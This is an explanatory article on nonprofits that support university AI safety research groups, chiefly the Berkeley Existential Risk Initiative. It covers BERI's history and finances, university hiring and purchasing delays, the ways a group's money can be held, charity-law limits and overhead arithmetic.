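# Nonprofit support organizations for university AI safety research

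## What a university support nonprofit is and how the model began

A university support nonprofit is a charity outside a university that gives a research group inside it staff, flexible funds, or help with purchasing and administration. In AI safety, the best-known example is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch founded in 2017 to help a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. BERI helps researchers who work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most of these researchers study AI.

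Suppose a professor needs a research assistant for one month, starting in two days. The professor has the money and perhaps even a candidate, but the university's hiring process will take longer than two days and possibly longer than the month. The professor instead asks a support nonprofit, whose staff agree terms with the assistant, sign the contract and make the payments. Sawyer Bernath, who ran BERI at the time, listed a hire of this kind among BERI's services in a February 2022 forum post, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*. He gave it one line, with no name or occasion, so it illustrates what researchers ask for but isn't evidence of how often BERI meets such a deadline. The rest of his list is more mundane: a copy editor, a monthly software subscription, a contractor in another country, and a purchase from a supplier that the university does not deal with.

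In April 2026, BERI advertised for a part-time assistant to Jaime Fernández Fisac, who leads the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. BERI would hire the assistant, who would work remotely for Fisac's lab for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The job would last six months at first, with an extension likely if the fundraising succeeded. Embedded staff are people who work day to day inside a university group while a support nonprofit employs or contracts them. BERI calls its whole arrangement with a group a collaboration, and the group remains part of its university.

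### The people and the money

The professor in these cases is a principal investigator, the academic who leads a research group and answers to the university for the group's projects and money. The investigator does not necessarily control that money. Outside research funds usually go to the university, which holds them for the investigator's work, and they come in two main forms.

A sponsored award is research money that a university receives under an agreement with terms, a budget and reporting requirements. If the budget covers a graduate student but not a copy editor, the investigator may have to ask permission before hiring the copy editor. A gift is money that a donor gives the university with few conditions and no promised result, so the investigator has far more room to change plans.

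The university also charges the research budget for indirect costs, or overhead, which cover buildings, administration and other shared services. Universities generally state this charge as a percentage of the research's direct costs. If the rate is 50 percent, an assistant who costs $6,000 takes $9,000 from the budget. Part of the extra $3,000 pays for the hiring and purchasing offices that the professor in the example found too slow.

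Neither form of funding solves the two-day problem. A gift might let the professor decide on an assistant that morning, but if the money is in a university account, the university still does the hiring under its own procedures. A support nonprofit carries out the transaction instead of the university. It may also hold discretionary funds, which a group can spend on needs that weren't specified in advance.

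BERI is a US public charity, a nonprofit that the tax authorities recognize under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such a charity pays no income tax on its charitable activities, and donors can generally deduct their gifts. In return, it must use its money for charitable purposes. A public charity differs from a private foundation, which typically draws its money from one family or company. BERI's *Transparency* page also lists a registration as a public benefit organization in the Netherlands. The money does not belong to the professor whose work it supports. When a principal investigator moves a purchase from the university to a charity, the charity becomes the responsible institution, and it is usually much smaller than the university.

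### Founding and the early grant programs

BERI became a legal entity in February 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled largely from BERI's own posts. Critch had just spent two years as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. According to his website, he also worked full-time from 2017 to 2021 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research center at UC Berkeley. CHAI was the first group BERI set out to help, so Critch, as BERI's founder, knew CHAI's needs firsthand and had an interest on both sides of the arrangement.

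The first large grant for this work came in July 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890. (Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.) The money was for BERI's core staff and for contractors and part-time employees who would assist CHAI. BERI had already helped the center with web development and event coordination, and the funder expected that BERI might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators.

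Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives a two-sentence rationale for funding BERI. Open Philanthropy's staff had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. They thought BERI could provide those services to CHAI and might plausibly do the same for other institutions later. The text is decent evidence of why a funder paid for the model. It is weak evidence of how badly universities handle such spending, because it gives no figures on delays or costs and BERI's staff reviewed it before publication.

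The guess about other institutions was right. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI grants to support specific groups: $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory, $35,000 for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group.

For its first few years, though, BERI was at least as much a grantmaker as a service provider. In September 2017 it announced a grants program, with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk. It added an experimental program of computing grants in December. That month Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and large donor to the field, gave about $5 million to the grants program. In January 2018 BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques,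 to help it buy a venue.

A grantmaker gives money to an organization to spend through its own administration, while a support nonprofit spends the money itself, handling the invoices and contracts for things a research group has asked for. The hard part of grantmaking is choosing recipients, and BERI chose organizations with close ties to Critch, who had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In January 2018, BERI set up a separate body called the BERI Support Fund. Timelines Wiki lists its purpose as more oversight of grantmaking, followed by the query "how?".

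A forum post from August 2019, listed with the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, announced that BERI was handing off Tallinn's grantmaking. BERI has since discontinued its early grant programs and the Support Fund. Its tax returns show the rise and fall of that first pool of money. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile on a website that republishes US nonprofits' filings, gives the totals.

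| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.28 | 0.67 | 7.61 |
| 2018 | 1.67 | 3.84 | 5.44 |
| 2019 | 0.86 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| 2020 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 2021 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| 2022 | 6.86 | 3.43 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 7.27 | 6.95 | 6.12 |
| 2024 | 5.76 | 7.57 | 4.31 |

### The turn to university groups

Bernath took over running BERI in 2020. That May, *BERI seeking new collaborators* (sawyer, 2020), which he posted under his first name, invited applications from a wider set of university groups and individual researchers. BERI had by then provided over $1 million of administrative and operational support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. Its total spending from 2017 through 2019 was about $8 million. If the two figures are comparable, this support, for which BERI is now known, made up about an eighth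 of its spending up to that point.

Open Philanthropy helped fund the expansion with $150,000 in general support for establishing new collaborations. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and about $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch advises. A year later BERI said it had provided over $6 million in university support since 2017. It also invited another round of applications, offering accepted groups free services that included help with equipment, software and food, and access to an Uber account.

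The number of groups BERI worked with grew quickly. It had 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and reported working with 37 university groups in January 2024. Over the previous year, it had taken on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year, and its full-time core staff had grown from one person to two. In April 2026, BERI announced "Coming Up for Air", its first blog post in nearly two years. The announcement reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and said that in 2025 "we exceeded $8.26M in grants".

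The reported count tripled in a little over two years, but the figures don't cover quite the same thing. The 2022 and 2024 figures count university groups, while the 2026 figure counts "collaborations", without a breakdown. It may include projects outside universities, since BERI had by then begun to describe itself as a home for those too.

BERI's new website adds to the confusion. Its home page lists "150+ collabs", labeled "groups and projects supported", next to other totals such as nine years of work and 550 people. This looks like a running total since 2017, which would be larger than the number active at any one time. But further down the page, BERI claims to have supported "over 115" groups and projects, and another version of that paragraph has "over 105". Most likely, somebody updated some of the numbers and missed others. It seems safe to say that BERI has on the order of a hundred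 current collaborations, but it is unclear how many of them are university research groups.

The number of collaborations is also a poor measure of their size, since a collaboration can be a full-time engineer or a software subscription. According to its tax return for 2024, BERI spent $3.73 million on its main university collaborations and under $200,000 on a trial program for a wider variety of academic groups. A funder who wants to know how much support a typical group receives would do better to ask for spending by group.

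### From university groups to sponsored projects

On an older version of its home page, BERI called collaboration with university research groups its "primary focus" and described no other work. The new home page lists fiscally sponsored projects alongside university collaborations. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. BERI offers both the collaborations and the sponsored projects financial management, human resources, grant administration and help with compliance.

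The practical overlap is large, since a fellowship program needs payroll and bookkeeping as much as a lab does. But a lab can rely on its university's lawyers, auditors and ethics committees, while a sponsored project may have only its sponsor. In that case, BERI is responsible for much of what a university would otherwise handle.

The practice changed well before the new website appeared. The first program listed in BERI's 2023 tax return, which is on Siviq, is the ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), an independent program that pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors for ten weeks. BERI spent $3.7 million on MATS that year, more than half of its total spending, and had both of the program's co-directors on its payroll. According to the 2024 return, also on Siviq, BERI spent another $3.2 million on MATS that year, compared with $3.9 million on all its university collaborations.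 By then MATS had its own charity, and BERI passed on $1.5 million to it as a grant.

University work made up only a little over half of BERI's spending in 2024, so its total budget is a poor measure of the size of that work. Some of the money, $250,000, went to Stanford, though people don't usually think of a support nonprofit as giving money to a university.

### The 2025 figure and the current leadership

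The $8.26 million "in grants" that BERI reported for 2025 is much more likely to be money it received than money it gave out, though the wording allows both. In 2024, according to Siviq's copy of the return, BERI took in $4.94 million in contributions and paid out $2.54 million in grants. Receiving $8.26 million in 2025 would be a rise of about two-thirds, whereas giving out that much would mean that BERI had more than tripled its grantmaking and given away more than its total spending in 2024.

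BERI's website provides a second, rougher check. It reports over $33 million in program spending since 2017, while BERI's tax returns show about $31.2 million in total spending through 2024, including management costs. If the $8.26 million was also outgoing grants, the total would exceed $39 million, which is hard to reconcile with the website's figure unless that figure leaves out most of 2025. The 2025 tax return will show whether the $8.26 million was grants paid, because the form lists contributions received and grants paid separately. Until then, the $8.26 million can't reliably be cited as the amount BERI gave to university groups.

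Elizabeth Cooper, previously Bernath's deputy, is now BERI's executive director. She took over after November 2024, when Bernath still signed the tax return in that role. His forum profile, under the username sawyer, now lists him as secretary and board member. Critch, the founder, remains president as a volunteer. His website gives the commitment as an hour a month in one place and an hour a week in another, so his part in daily operations is evidently small.

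Cooper is already looking for her successor. In April 2026, BERI advertised for a deputy director who could run the organization independently within one to two years, at a salary of $110,000 to $150,000. The job covers budgets, hiring, international payments, contracts, audits and fundraising, which BERI estimated a larger organization would divide among five or six people.

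## What universities make slow, and why

Open Philanthropy's staff had only an impression that universities find it hard to spend money flexibly when they first funded BERI. A research group can check whether this is true of its own university before looking for outside help, because universities publish many of their rules and some of their waiting times.

The group can start with its last ten or so requests that went badly and record when each need arose, when the complete paperwork went in, when each office approved it, and when the person started or the goods arrived. If most of the days passed before the paperwork was complete, the group probably needs a good administrator. If the request sat in a central office, the group needs to know which rule that office was applying. Sometimes the university refused a request rather than delaying it, as with the hiring freeze at Oxford's Future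 of Humanity Institute.

Most of the rules below come from the University of California (UC), because BERI began at its Berkeley campus. UC is public, so state law sets some of its purchasing rules. Those state rules don't apply to private universities, but the federal rules on federal money do.

### Creating and filling a staff post

For a professor in a hurry, the main difference between kinds of staff job is whether the university must advertise them. *Type of Employee Appointments* (2023), a guide for supervisors at the Lawrence Hall of Science, Berkeley's public science center, says the university must advertise career appointments, which are at least half-time and have no end date, and contract appointments, which last up to a year and are renewable. A limited appointment can't exceed 900 hours in any 12 months, and the supervisor may skip the advertisement if there is already a candidate.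 Student jobs don't need to be advertised either. All of these jobs require a memo justifying the post, a job description and a hiring form.

The assistant the professor wanted for one month, starting in two days, would work about 170 hours, well inside the limit. Berkeley's rules on competition wouldn't delay that hire, provided the job has the right title. Limited appointments can't be used for academic or union-represented titles, and many research-support jobs at UC are union-represented. Processing would still take time. At Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that UC manages next to the campus, a hire without recruitment typically takes five to seven business days. On that timing the assistant would start several days late, which matters in a one-month job but is far shorter than a delay of months.

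An advertised post takes much longer. UC Santa Cruz's *Turnaround Times* allows ten business days to review a request to open a job. At the University of California Office of the President (UCOP), managers must check the applications from the first 14 days for certain priority candidates, such as former staff with a right to recall, and consider them before anyone else. With both delays, about four weeks pass before a manager reads an ordinary application. For academic posts outside the regular faculty, a category that includes many professional researchers, UC Santa Cruz's *Hiring staff, students, & faculty* gives a total of three to four months, including at least 30 days of advertising.

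Advertising gives people outside the professor's circle a chance at a job in a public institution. Berkeley protects that chance with another rule, described in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Employee Appointment Management* (2023). A supervisor can ask to move a temporary employee into a longer job without a new search only if there was a search for the original job. Without this rule, a professor could hire a friend for a few weeks and then make the job permanent. A group that might want to keep its temporary assistant should therefore advertise at the start, even when it doesn't have to.

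Budget controls add further steps. UC announced a systemwide hiring freeze in March 2025. To request an exception, supervisors in UC Berkeley's research units had to complete the *VCR Hiring Freeze Exception Request Form* (2025), explaining what critical need the job met, what would go wrong without it, and how likely the funding was to last. The fund manager then had to approve the request.

Other parts of UC applied the freeze differently. Inside UCR's *Campus response to systemwide hiring freeze* (2025) lists blanket exceptions at the Riverside campus for student workers, postdocs, agency temps, consultants and independent contractors. UC ANR, the university's agriculture division, exempted jobs fully funded by a contract or grant, but its exceptions did not mention gifts. Gift money is usually more flexible than contract or grant money, but hiring with it may have been slower that year.

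The clearest before-and-after figures come from UCLA. In *UCLA professors express concern over new hiring review, limited student research* (Muchnik and Suresh, 2025), an earth scientist said that hiring a student had taken about three weeks under a new review, instead of the day it would have taken before. A political scientist had waited more than six weeks. But the chair of chemistry had heard of no difficulties in his department, where undergraduates often do research for course credit or on fellowships, which may not require formal hiring. These are only three accounts in a student newspaper, but they suggest asking how a neighboring department manages before concluding that the university can't do something.

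### Engaging a contractor abroad

If the group wants to pay a programmer in another country for a few weeks' work, the department prepares a statement of work that covers deliverables, data security and who will own the results, according to UC Berkeley's *Order documentation and bidding guidelines* (2019). The contractor supplies a dated proposal on letterhead, a conflict-of-interest form and proof of insurance. A contractor without insurance can join a university program for about $500 a year, which is half the fee for a $1,000 job.

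The department must also complete a worksheet on whether the person qualifies as a contractor. US tax law distinguishes employees from independent contractors, and an employer who misclassifies a worker can owe payroll taxes and penalties. A programmer who works daily under the professor's direction looks much more like an employee than one who delivers a finished tool. The university requires this paperwork before anyone buys the service, so a professor who lets the contractor start first has broken the rule.

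Payees abroad also need different tax forms. An individual usually completes a W-8BEN, which certifies to the payer that the person is not a US taxpayer. The university must then add the contractor to its payment system. The University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire's *Supplier Information* lists two to three business days for setting up a supplier if everyone follows the steps, plus up to 14 more days for one approval stage.

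Another set of checks comes from labor agreements. The University of California's *Systemwide Review of Proposed Presidential Policy BFB-BUS-43* (2026) contains the purchasing policy that took effect in January 2026. The policy restricts outside contracts for work done by two union bargaining units, mainly patient care and campus services. This restriction is unlikely to cover a research programmer. But if any service contract would displace university staff, the department must file a formal notice, and two central offices must certify it before the university can sign.

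Berkeley's guidelines tie a contractor's fee to scheduled deliverables and allow hourly rates only to calculate that fee. This works for a website but is awkward for research help, such as an engineer trying three ways of measuring something to see whether any of them works.

### Buying from a new supplier

People often blame competitive bidding for slow purchases. For most things that a small AI safety group buys, it isn't the cause. Berkeley's 2019 guidelines set these thresholds:

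| Value of order | Federal money | Gifts and other non-federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | No competition if the price is reasonable | No competition if the price is reasonable |
| Over $10,000 and under $100,000 | Informal proposals from at least three suppliers | Three proposals encouraged but not required |
| $100,000 to under $250,000 | Formal bidding, with an exception for certified small businesses | Formal bidding, with an exception for certified small businesses |

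The 2026 policy loosens the rules for mid-sized purchases by letting each campus set a threshold of up to $50,000 below which it needs no competing quotes, even with federal money. A group should ask for its campus's current figure. Formal bidding still starts at $100,000 a year because California law requires it. These rules are meant to get good value for public money and give other suppliers a fair chance, which is also why nobody may split one large order into several small ones.

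Formal bidding is slow. The University of North Texas System's *Policy and Requirements* allows up to 120 days for bids on purchases over $50,000, but only three to five business days for many purchases that use an existing cooperative contract. A group that needs a lot of computing should therefore check whether its university already has a contract with a big supplier.

For small purchases, the more likely obstacle is that the supplier isn't yet in the university's system. The University of Arkansas' *New Way to Get Help With Supplier Setup in PaymentWorks* reports an average setup time of just over 28 days. Setup includes registration and a check on the supplier's bank details, which protects the university from paying an impostor. Some Arkansas departments consistently finished in under 14 days.

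Contract terms can also delay a purchase. UC's policy requires a written agreement that includes the university's own terms, and the buyer must record a reason for using the supplier's standard agreement instead. Hardware and software should also be accessible to people with disabilities as far as feasible. A company selling $30 monthly software subscriptions has little reason to negotiate with a university's buyer, so settling the terms may take far longer than approving the price.

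Even an ordinary order requires some local knowledge. *Bear Buy*, a guide to Berkeley's purchasing system from the Materials Project research group, tells new members to connect to the campus network and get a set of accounting codes from a particular colleague. Some must also pass the order to someone with permission to submit it. A visiting researcher who doesn't know the colleague could lose a day on each of these steps, though none looks long.

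### Reimbursing an expense

A university employee who buys a train ticket for a conference normally submits a claim through an expense system. Under UCOP's *Supplier Management*, however, a non-employee needs a supplier record before the office can reimburse them. A visiting speaker with a $60 ticket therefore goes through a version of the same set-up as a company that wants to sell computers to the university.

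UCOP gives no typical time for this, and other campuses may do it differently. The records let an auditor trace who received public money and for what, but the effort hardly varies with the amount. In the largest US survey on research administration, investigators complained that justifying a small purchase was as hard as justifying a large one, and included travel reimbursements among their examples. Where possible, a group can avoid the problem by having the university book and pay for a visitor's travel directly.

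### How much research time administration takes

That survey comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of federal agencies and universities that tries to reduce paperwork on federal grants. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analyzed responses from 13,453 principal investigators with active federal grants at 111 institutions, a response rate of 26 percent. On average, the investigators estimated that 42 percent of their research time on federally funded projects went to meeting requirements rather than to active research.

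More than half of that 42 percent was writing. Proposals took 15.4 percent of research time and reports took 7.6 percent. Administration took 5.7 percent before an award and 13.6 percent after it. The work after an award includes most hiring and purchasing, along with accounting and the continuing paperwork for ethics and safety. A support nonprofit that took over every hire and purchase would recover only part of the 13.6 percent.

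The FDP repeated the survey in 2018, with more than 11,000 researchers (Licitra, *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*). The share had risen to 44.3 percent, or about 12 hours a week, and the burden was heavier at public universities (Masucci, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, 2025). The 44.3 percent figure still seems to be the newest national one. COGR, an association of research universities, cites the same surveys in its *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025).

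The figure is often quoted without the qualification about federal funding. In its introduction, the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) gives it as over 40 percent of the typical academic's research time, without mentioning that the FDP asked only about federal projects. The figure may not apply to an AI safety group funded mainly by gifts.

The surveys also miss the delay that matters to the professor with the two-day deadline, because they count hours of work rather than days of waiting. A ten-day review of a job request might take only twenty minutes of the professor's time and still ruin the project. There seems to be no comparable survey of how long university hires and purchases take, so the remaining sources are published target times and a group's own records.

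The FDP surveys do support giving researchers more administrative help. In 2012, the investigators surveyed thought that adequate help would free about four hours a week for active research. These are guesses by people with a reason to want an assistant, and nobody checked them against investigators who got one.

### Remedies inside the university

The first thing to ask a slow office is where its rule comes from, because a university can change an approval step it created, but a department can't waive the California law on bidding. The National Academies' report describes universities as often risk-averse, reading federal requirements in the strictest way even when a more lenient reading would comply.

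A gift account is enough to avoid delays caused by the funder's terms. At Berkeley it also removes some purchasing steps. Under the 2019 guidelines, departments had to justify their choice of supplier and price in writing for purchases starting at $10,000 with federal money, but $100,000 with other money. The rules on advertising jobs, classifying contractors and setting up suppliers still apply.

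For a group with a steady flow of requests, a dedicated research administrator is probably the best remedy. The Arkansas departments that set up suppliers in half the average time used the same system as the other departments. They may have had easier suppliers, but the university based a new help service on their methods. A full-time administrator is hard to justify for one investigator. If the FDP estimates are right, the help saves an investigator four hours a week, so six investigators sharing an administrator would save 24 hours a week between them.

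Delegated purchasing authority lets someone in a department buy things up to a set value without going through the central purchasing office. It suits small, frequent, routine purchases. UC's contract and grant manual (UCOP, *Chapter 16*) provides for low-value purchase authorizations, and the 2026 policy encourages payment by card to speed things up. A trusted staff member with a purchasing card can handle most supplies, and subscriptions if the terms are acceptable.

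Temporary staff can cover event work, data entry or an administrator's leave. Agency temps may remain available even in a hiring freeze, as Riverside's exceptions show. An agency is less useful when the professor wants a particular machine-learning engineer. Berkeley Lab also warns that a university may have to pay a conversion fee if it later hires an agency worker. For smaller technical jobs, a student appointment is often the simplest choice, since Berkeley doesn't require a search and students can work up to 19.5 hours a week without becoming eligible for benefits.

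These remedies don't cover every case. A group may need a specific person abroad next week, or an assistant shared by researchers at three universities, and a purchasing card or extra administrator won't make either easy to arrange.

### Whether AI safety research is a special case

Some AI safety groups need things that universities aren't set up to provide quickly, such as engineers to build tests for AI systems and designers to present the results to people outside academia. Their work may produce software, a workshop or advice to a government rather than a paper. A professor filling out Berkeley's hiring freeze form would have found it harder to justify a web developer as a critical need than a replacement laboratory safety officer.

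Bernath doubted that this made the field unusual. In his 2022 forum post, he asked whether researchers on global poverty and animal welfare needed the same service. He thought it unlikely that existential-risk researchers alone met such hurdles because they kept attempting strange, unpublishable projects that confused university systems. His doubt carries some weight because it would have suited BERI to argue that its clients had special needs.

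The evidence mostly supports him. The UCLA professors who complained about the hiring review worked in earth science and political science. In the FDP survey, researchers from many fields described slow hiring and rigid rules about suppliers. Many safety researchers have a lighter administrative load than average, because they don't run clinical trials or keep animals. Investigators who dealt only with the common requirements on finances, staff and time reporting lost an estimated 40 percent of their research time, compared with 46 percent for those with the heaviest mix of requirements.

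One reader of Bernath's post suggested that BERI grew up around existential risk because, among the causes popular on that forum, work on the long-term future was much more likely to take place at universities, and in large centers. Bernath replied that BERI also helped individual professors. Another plausible reason is that Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were willing to pay for this kind of support in this field, while a chemist with the same complaint may have no such donor.

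A better argument for special treatment is that delay may harm AI safety research more than other research. AI models change within months, so a test of a current model can lose much of its value while a job request waits for review. That is a reason to pay for speed on projects with real deadlines, but not for a group whose slow requests were mostly for copy editing and office supplies.

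## Choosing who holds the money and on what terms

A group has the most choice about its money before a donor gives it. Once a university accepts a gift or an award, it owns the money and spends it under its own procedures, so a support nonprofit can usually help only with new money. Whoever holds the money normally employs the people it pays for and is responsible for the contracts. The holder can also refuse a request, even one the donor and the professor both like.

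Five arrangements are common. The table splits fiscal sponsorship into its two main forms because they differ in who employs the staff and who bears the legal risk.

| Arrangement | Who owns the money | Who employs the staff | Who bears the liability | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored award to the university | University, on the funder's terms | University | University | University, and the funder for some changes of plan |
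| Gift to the university | University | University | University | University |
| Foundation tied to the university | Foundation, until it passes the money on | Usually the university | Each for what it does itself | Foundation and university |
| Support nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit, for the people it pays | Nonprofit for its own staff and contracts, university for the rest of the group | Nonprofit, and the university for anything on its premises |
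| Sponsorship with the project inside the sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Sponsorship by regranting | Sponsor, then the body that receives the grant | The receiving body | Mostly the receiving body | Sponsor before the grant, receiving body afterwards |

Suppose a group wants to pay a programmer in another country $8,000. If the money is a sponsored award, the university checks whether the budget covers a programmer and may have to ask the funder. If the money is a gift to the university, the university doesn't need to ask the funder, but its purchasing rules still apply. If a support nonprofit holds the money, its staff decide whether the job fits its purposes and the donor's terms, then sign the contract themselves. The university isn't involved in that payment, though it may still object to giving the programmer a login.

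### Awards and gifts to the university

The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) requires staff to classify money as a gift or a sponsored award based on its terms, whatever the donor calls it. Private foundations call nearly everything they give a grant, and UC treats some of those grants as gifts. Federal money is always a sponsored award. So is money that gives the funder rights over the university's intellectual property, or that involves testing proprietary software the funder supplies.

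Under the rule on software, if an AI company gives a Berkeley lab $50,000 along with an unreleased model to evaluate, the lab can't take the money as a gift, even if the company calls it one.

In other cases, the staff weigh several signs. A precise scope of work, a detailed technical report, a fixed end date and a duty to return unspent money all point to a sponsored award. With a gift, the donor gives the money irrevocably and the university keeps control of how to use it. The donor can still name a purpose, agree on a general budget and ask for a short report. (UC ANR's *Gifts versus Grants* describes gifts more strictly, as money for which the donor requires no reports at all.)

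For a group with irregular needs, the duty to return unspent money may be the most important term. If a group spends only $25,000 of a one-year, $40,000 award, it may have to return the other $15,000. With a gift, it could keep that money for the following year.

A group can't get these advantages by relabeling an award. UC forbids its employees to misdescribe support to avoid overhead or gift fees, and a funder's refusal to pay overhead doesn't change the classification. A group that wants a gift has to persuade the donor to actually give up deliverables. Some donors reasonably refuse, because a gift gives them little recourse if the group loses interest in the project.

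UC's contract and grant manual also requires principal investigators to seek full recovery of indirect costs from all sponsors, including private ones. If a foundation's policy doesn't allow UC's rate, the campus can approve an exception before the investigator submits the proposal. UC strongly discourages these exceptions, arguing that each one reduces the money for administration and buildings. An investigator with a foundation offer should ask about an exception early, because it adds another approval.

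### A foundation tied to the university

Many universities have a separate foundation that raises and holds gifts for them. For example, UC set up the Berkeley Lab Foundation in 2013 to support Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that works under a contract with the US Department of Energy. According to the Lab, it can't accept equipment, endowments, stock, bequests, or donations for buildings and other needs outside research. The Foundation can accept many of these, including money for conferences and gifts to be spent partly at the Lab and partly at UC campuses.

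The Foundation charges the Lab nothing for this, but the Lab still adds its own overhead to whatever it spends, and most of its other rules still apply. Under Berkeley Lab's *Contractor Supported Research (CSR)* (2024), the Lab may not spend any of a gift of more than $100,000 until the research division, the gift coordinator, the Department of Energy's site office, the Lab's director and UC's Office of the President have approved its use, in that order. Money from the Foundation needs all of these approvals except the one from the Office of the President.

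The Lab must spend the money it receives on the same terms as government funds, and it can't use that money to top up a federally funded project. The Foundation therefore works well for a donor who wants to give stock or pay for a conference, but it would be much less useful to a researcher who wants the Lab to hire someone within days.

Other university foundations may have more freedom, since most don't serve a national laboratory. A group should find out whether its foundation can hire people and pay suppliers itself. If the foundation can only transfer money to a university account, the group will still have to deal with the university's hiring and purchasing offices.

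### Support nonprofits and fiscal sponsors

A support nonprofit holds the group's money and spends it for the group, so the nonprofit and the university each bear part of the legal responsibility. The nonprofit owes the tax if it misclassifies a programmer as a contractor, while the university is responsible if a graduate student gets hurt in the lab. Some cases involve both, such as an engineer on the nonprofit's payroll leaking data from a university server, and a written agreement should cover those before anyone starts work.

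Fiscal sponsorship suits a project that has no institution of its own. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, a consortium that puts natural history literature online, uses it to employ staff, manage grants and receive tax-deductible donations. The library's *What is fiscal sponsorship and why has BHL adopted it?* explains that the sponsor does not pay for any of this, so the project still has to raise its own money.

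Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes the two main forms of sponsorship. Educopia is a US nonprofit that sponsors projects in libraries and publishing. In what US sponsors call Model A, the project has no legal existence apart from the sponsor, which employs its staff and takes all legal responsibility for it. In Model C, the sponsor receives donations for a separate body and regrants them to that body, which hires its own staff and signs its own contracts.

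Model C rarely solves a university lab's problem, because a lab is usually not a separate legal entity. The sponsor would have to regrant the money to the university, where the usual procedures apply, or the researchers would have to set up their own organization. Model A avoids both steps, and BERI's collaborations work in much the same way for the group activities that BERI pays for.

MATS, the research training program, used something like both forms at BERI. Its directors were first on BERI's payroll, and the program later had its own charity. Running its own payroll is a lot of work, so a project should have a good reason to want Model C, such as having grown too large for a sponsor to comfortably take responsibility for it.

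### What charity law asks of the holder

A charity that holds money for a research group must actually control it. The professor can recommend purchases, and the charity will probably approve most of them, but it must be free to refuse and must keep records of where the money went. If a donor gives money on condition that the charity pass it to a particular person, the tax authorities can treat it as a gift to that person, which isn't deductible. An agreement that obliges the charity to pay for whatever the professor requests is therefore a bad sign.

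The charity must also spend the money on charitable purposes. Scientific research and education both count, so this is seldom a problem for a lab, but it can be for an AI governance group. A US public charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying on legislation, and it may not support candidates for office. A policy researcher who wants to campaign for a bill should ask the charity how much of that work it can fund.

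Private benefit is the limit professors are most likely to run into. The charity can pay for a research laptop or a flight to a conference, because any benefit to the professor is incidental to the work. It can't pay for a family holiday after the conference or give the professor a computer as a present. Hiring the professor's spouse as an editor might be lawful if the pay is reasonable, but someone with no stake in the decision should make it.

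The rules are stricter for insiders, meaning people with substantial influence over the charity, such as founders and directors. An insider who receives more from the charity than their services are worth must return the excess and pay a 25 percent tax on it. This was relevant to BERI because its founder worked at the first center it helped.

Finally, the charity has to respect the donor's restrictions. If a donor gives $20,000 for one lab's computing and the lab turns out not to need it, the charity can't redirect the money to another lab on its own, but it can ask the donor to change the terms. A group therefore has good reason to ask for broad wording at the start. If the gift is "to support the lab's research on AI safety" rather than "for computing," the lab could also use it to pay an editor in the second year.

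Discretionary funds are flexible because the donor and the holder have agreed to decide on the details later. The money never belongs to the professor. A university likewise keeps control of research gifts, even when they carry a professor's name.

A group can check much of this before it chooses who will hold its money. BERI publishes its bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy, tax filings and several years of audited accounts. If a new charity has no audits yet, the group could ask who approves a payment when the executive director has a personal connection to the payee.

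### How much of $100,000 reaches the work

Universities and sponsors state their charges in different ways, which makes a direct comparison of the percentages misleading. A university adds overhead to direct costs. If the total is T and the indirect-cost rate is r, the group spends D directly and the university takes rD, so D + rD = T and

D = T / (1 + r).

A gift levy or a sponsor's fee comes off the total. If the fee is f, the group has

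D = T(1 − f).

A rate of r is equivalent to a fee of r / (1 + r), so a 50 percent rate takes a third of the total, while a 50 percent fee takes half.

Federal rates are the highest published charges. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) lists Berkeley's latest rate for on-campus research as 60.5 percent, up from 50.4 percent in 2001–02. UC's expired rates stay in force provisionally until the university and the government agree on new ones. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* gives a provisional rate of 62 percent for most on-campus federal research from July 2026. MIT may have to adjust charges on existing awards once it settles the final rate.

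UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets a levy of 10.5 percent on research gifts and 5 percent on other gifts. Berkeley last revised this policy in 2021 and was due to review it by June 2025, so a donor should confirm the figures. UCLA lists a one-time gift fee of 6.5 percent. The fiscal sponsor Educopia charges 15 percent of revenue under Model A and 10 percent under Model C for projects that join after June 2026.

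Private foundations often limit the overhead they will pay, and each sets its own limit. For illustration, the table assumes a limit of 10 percent of direct costs.

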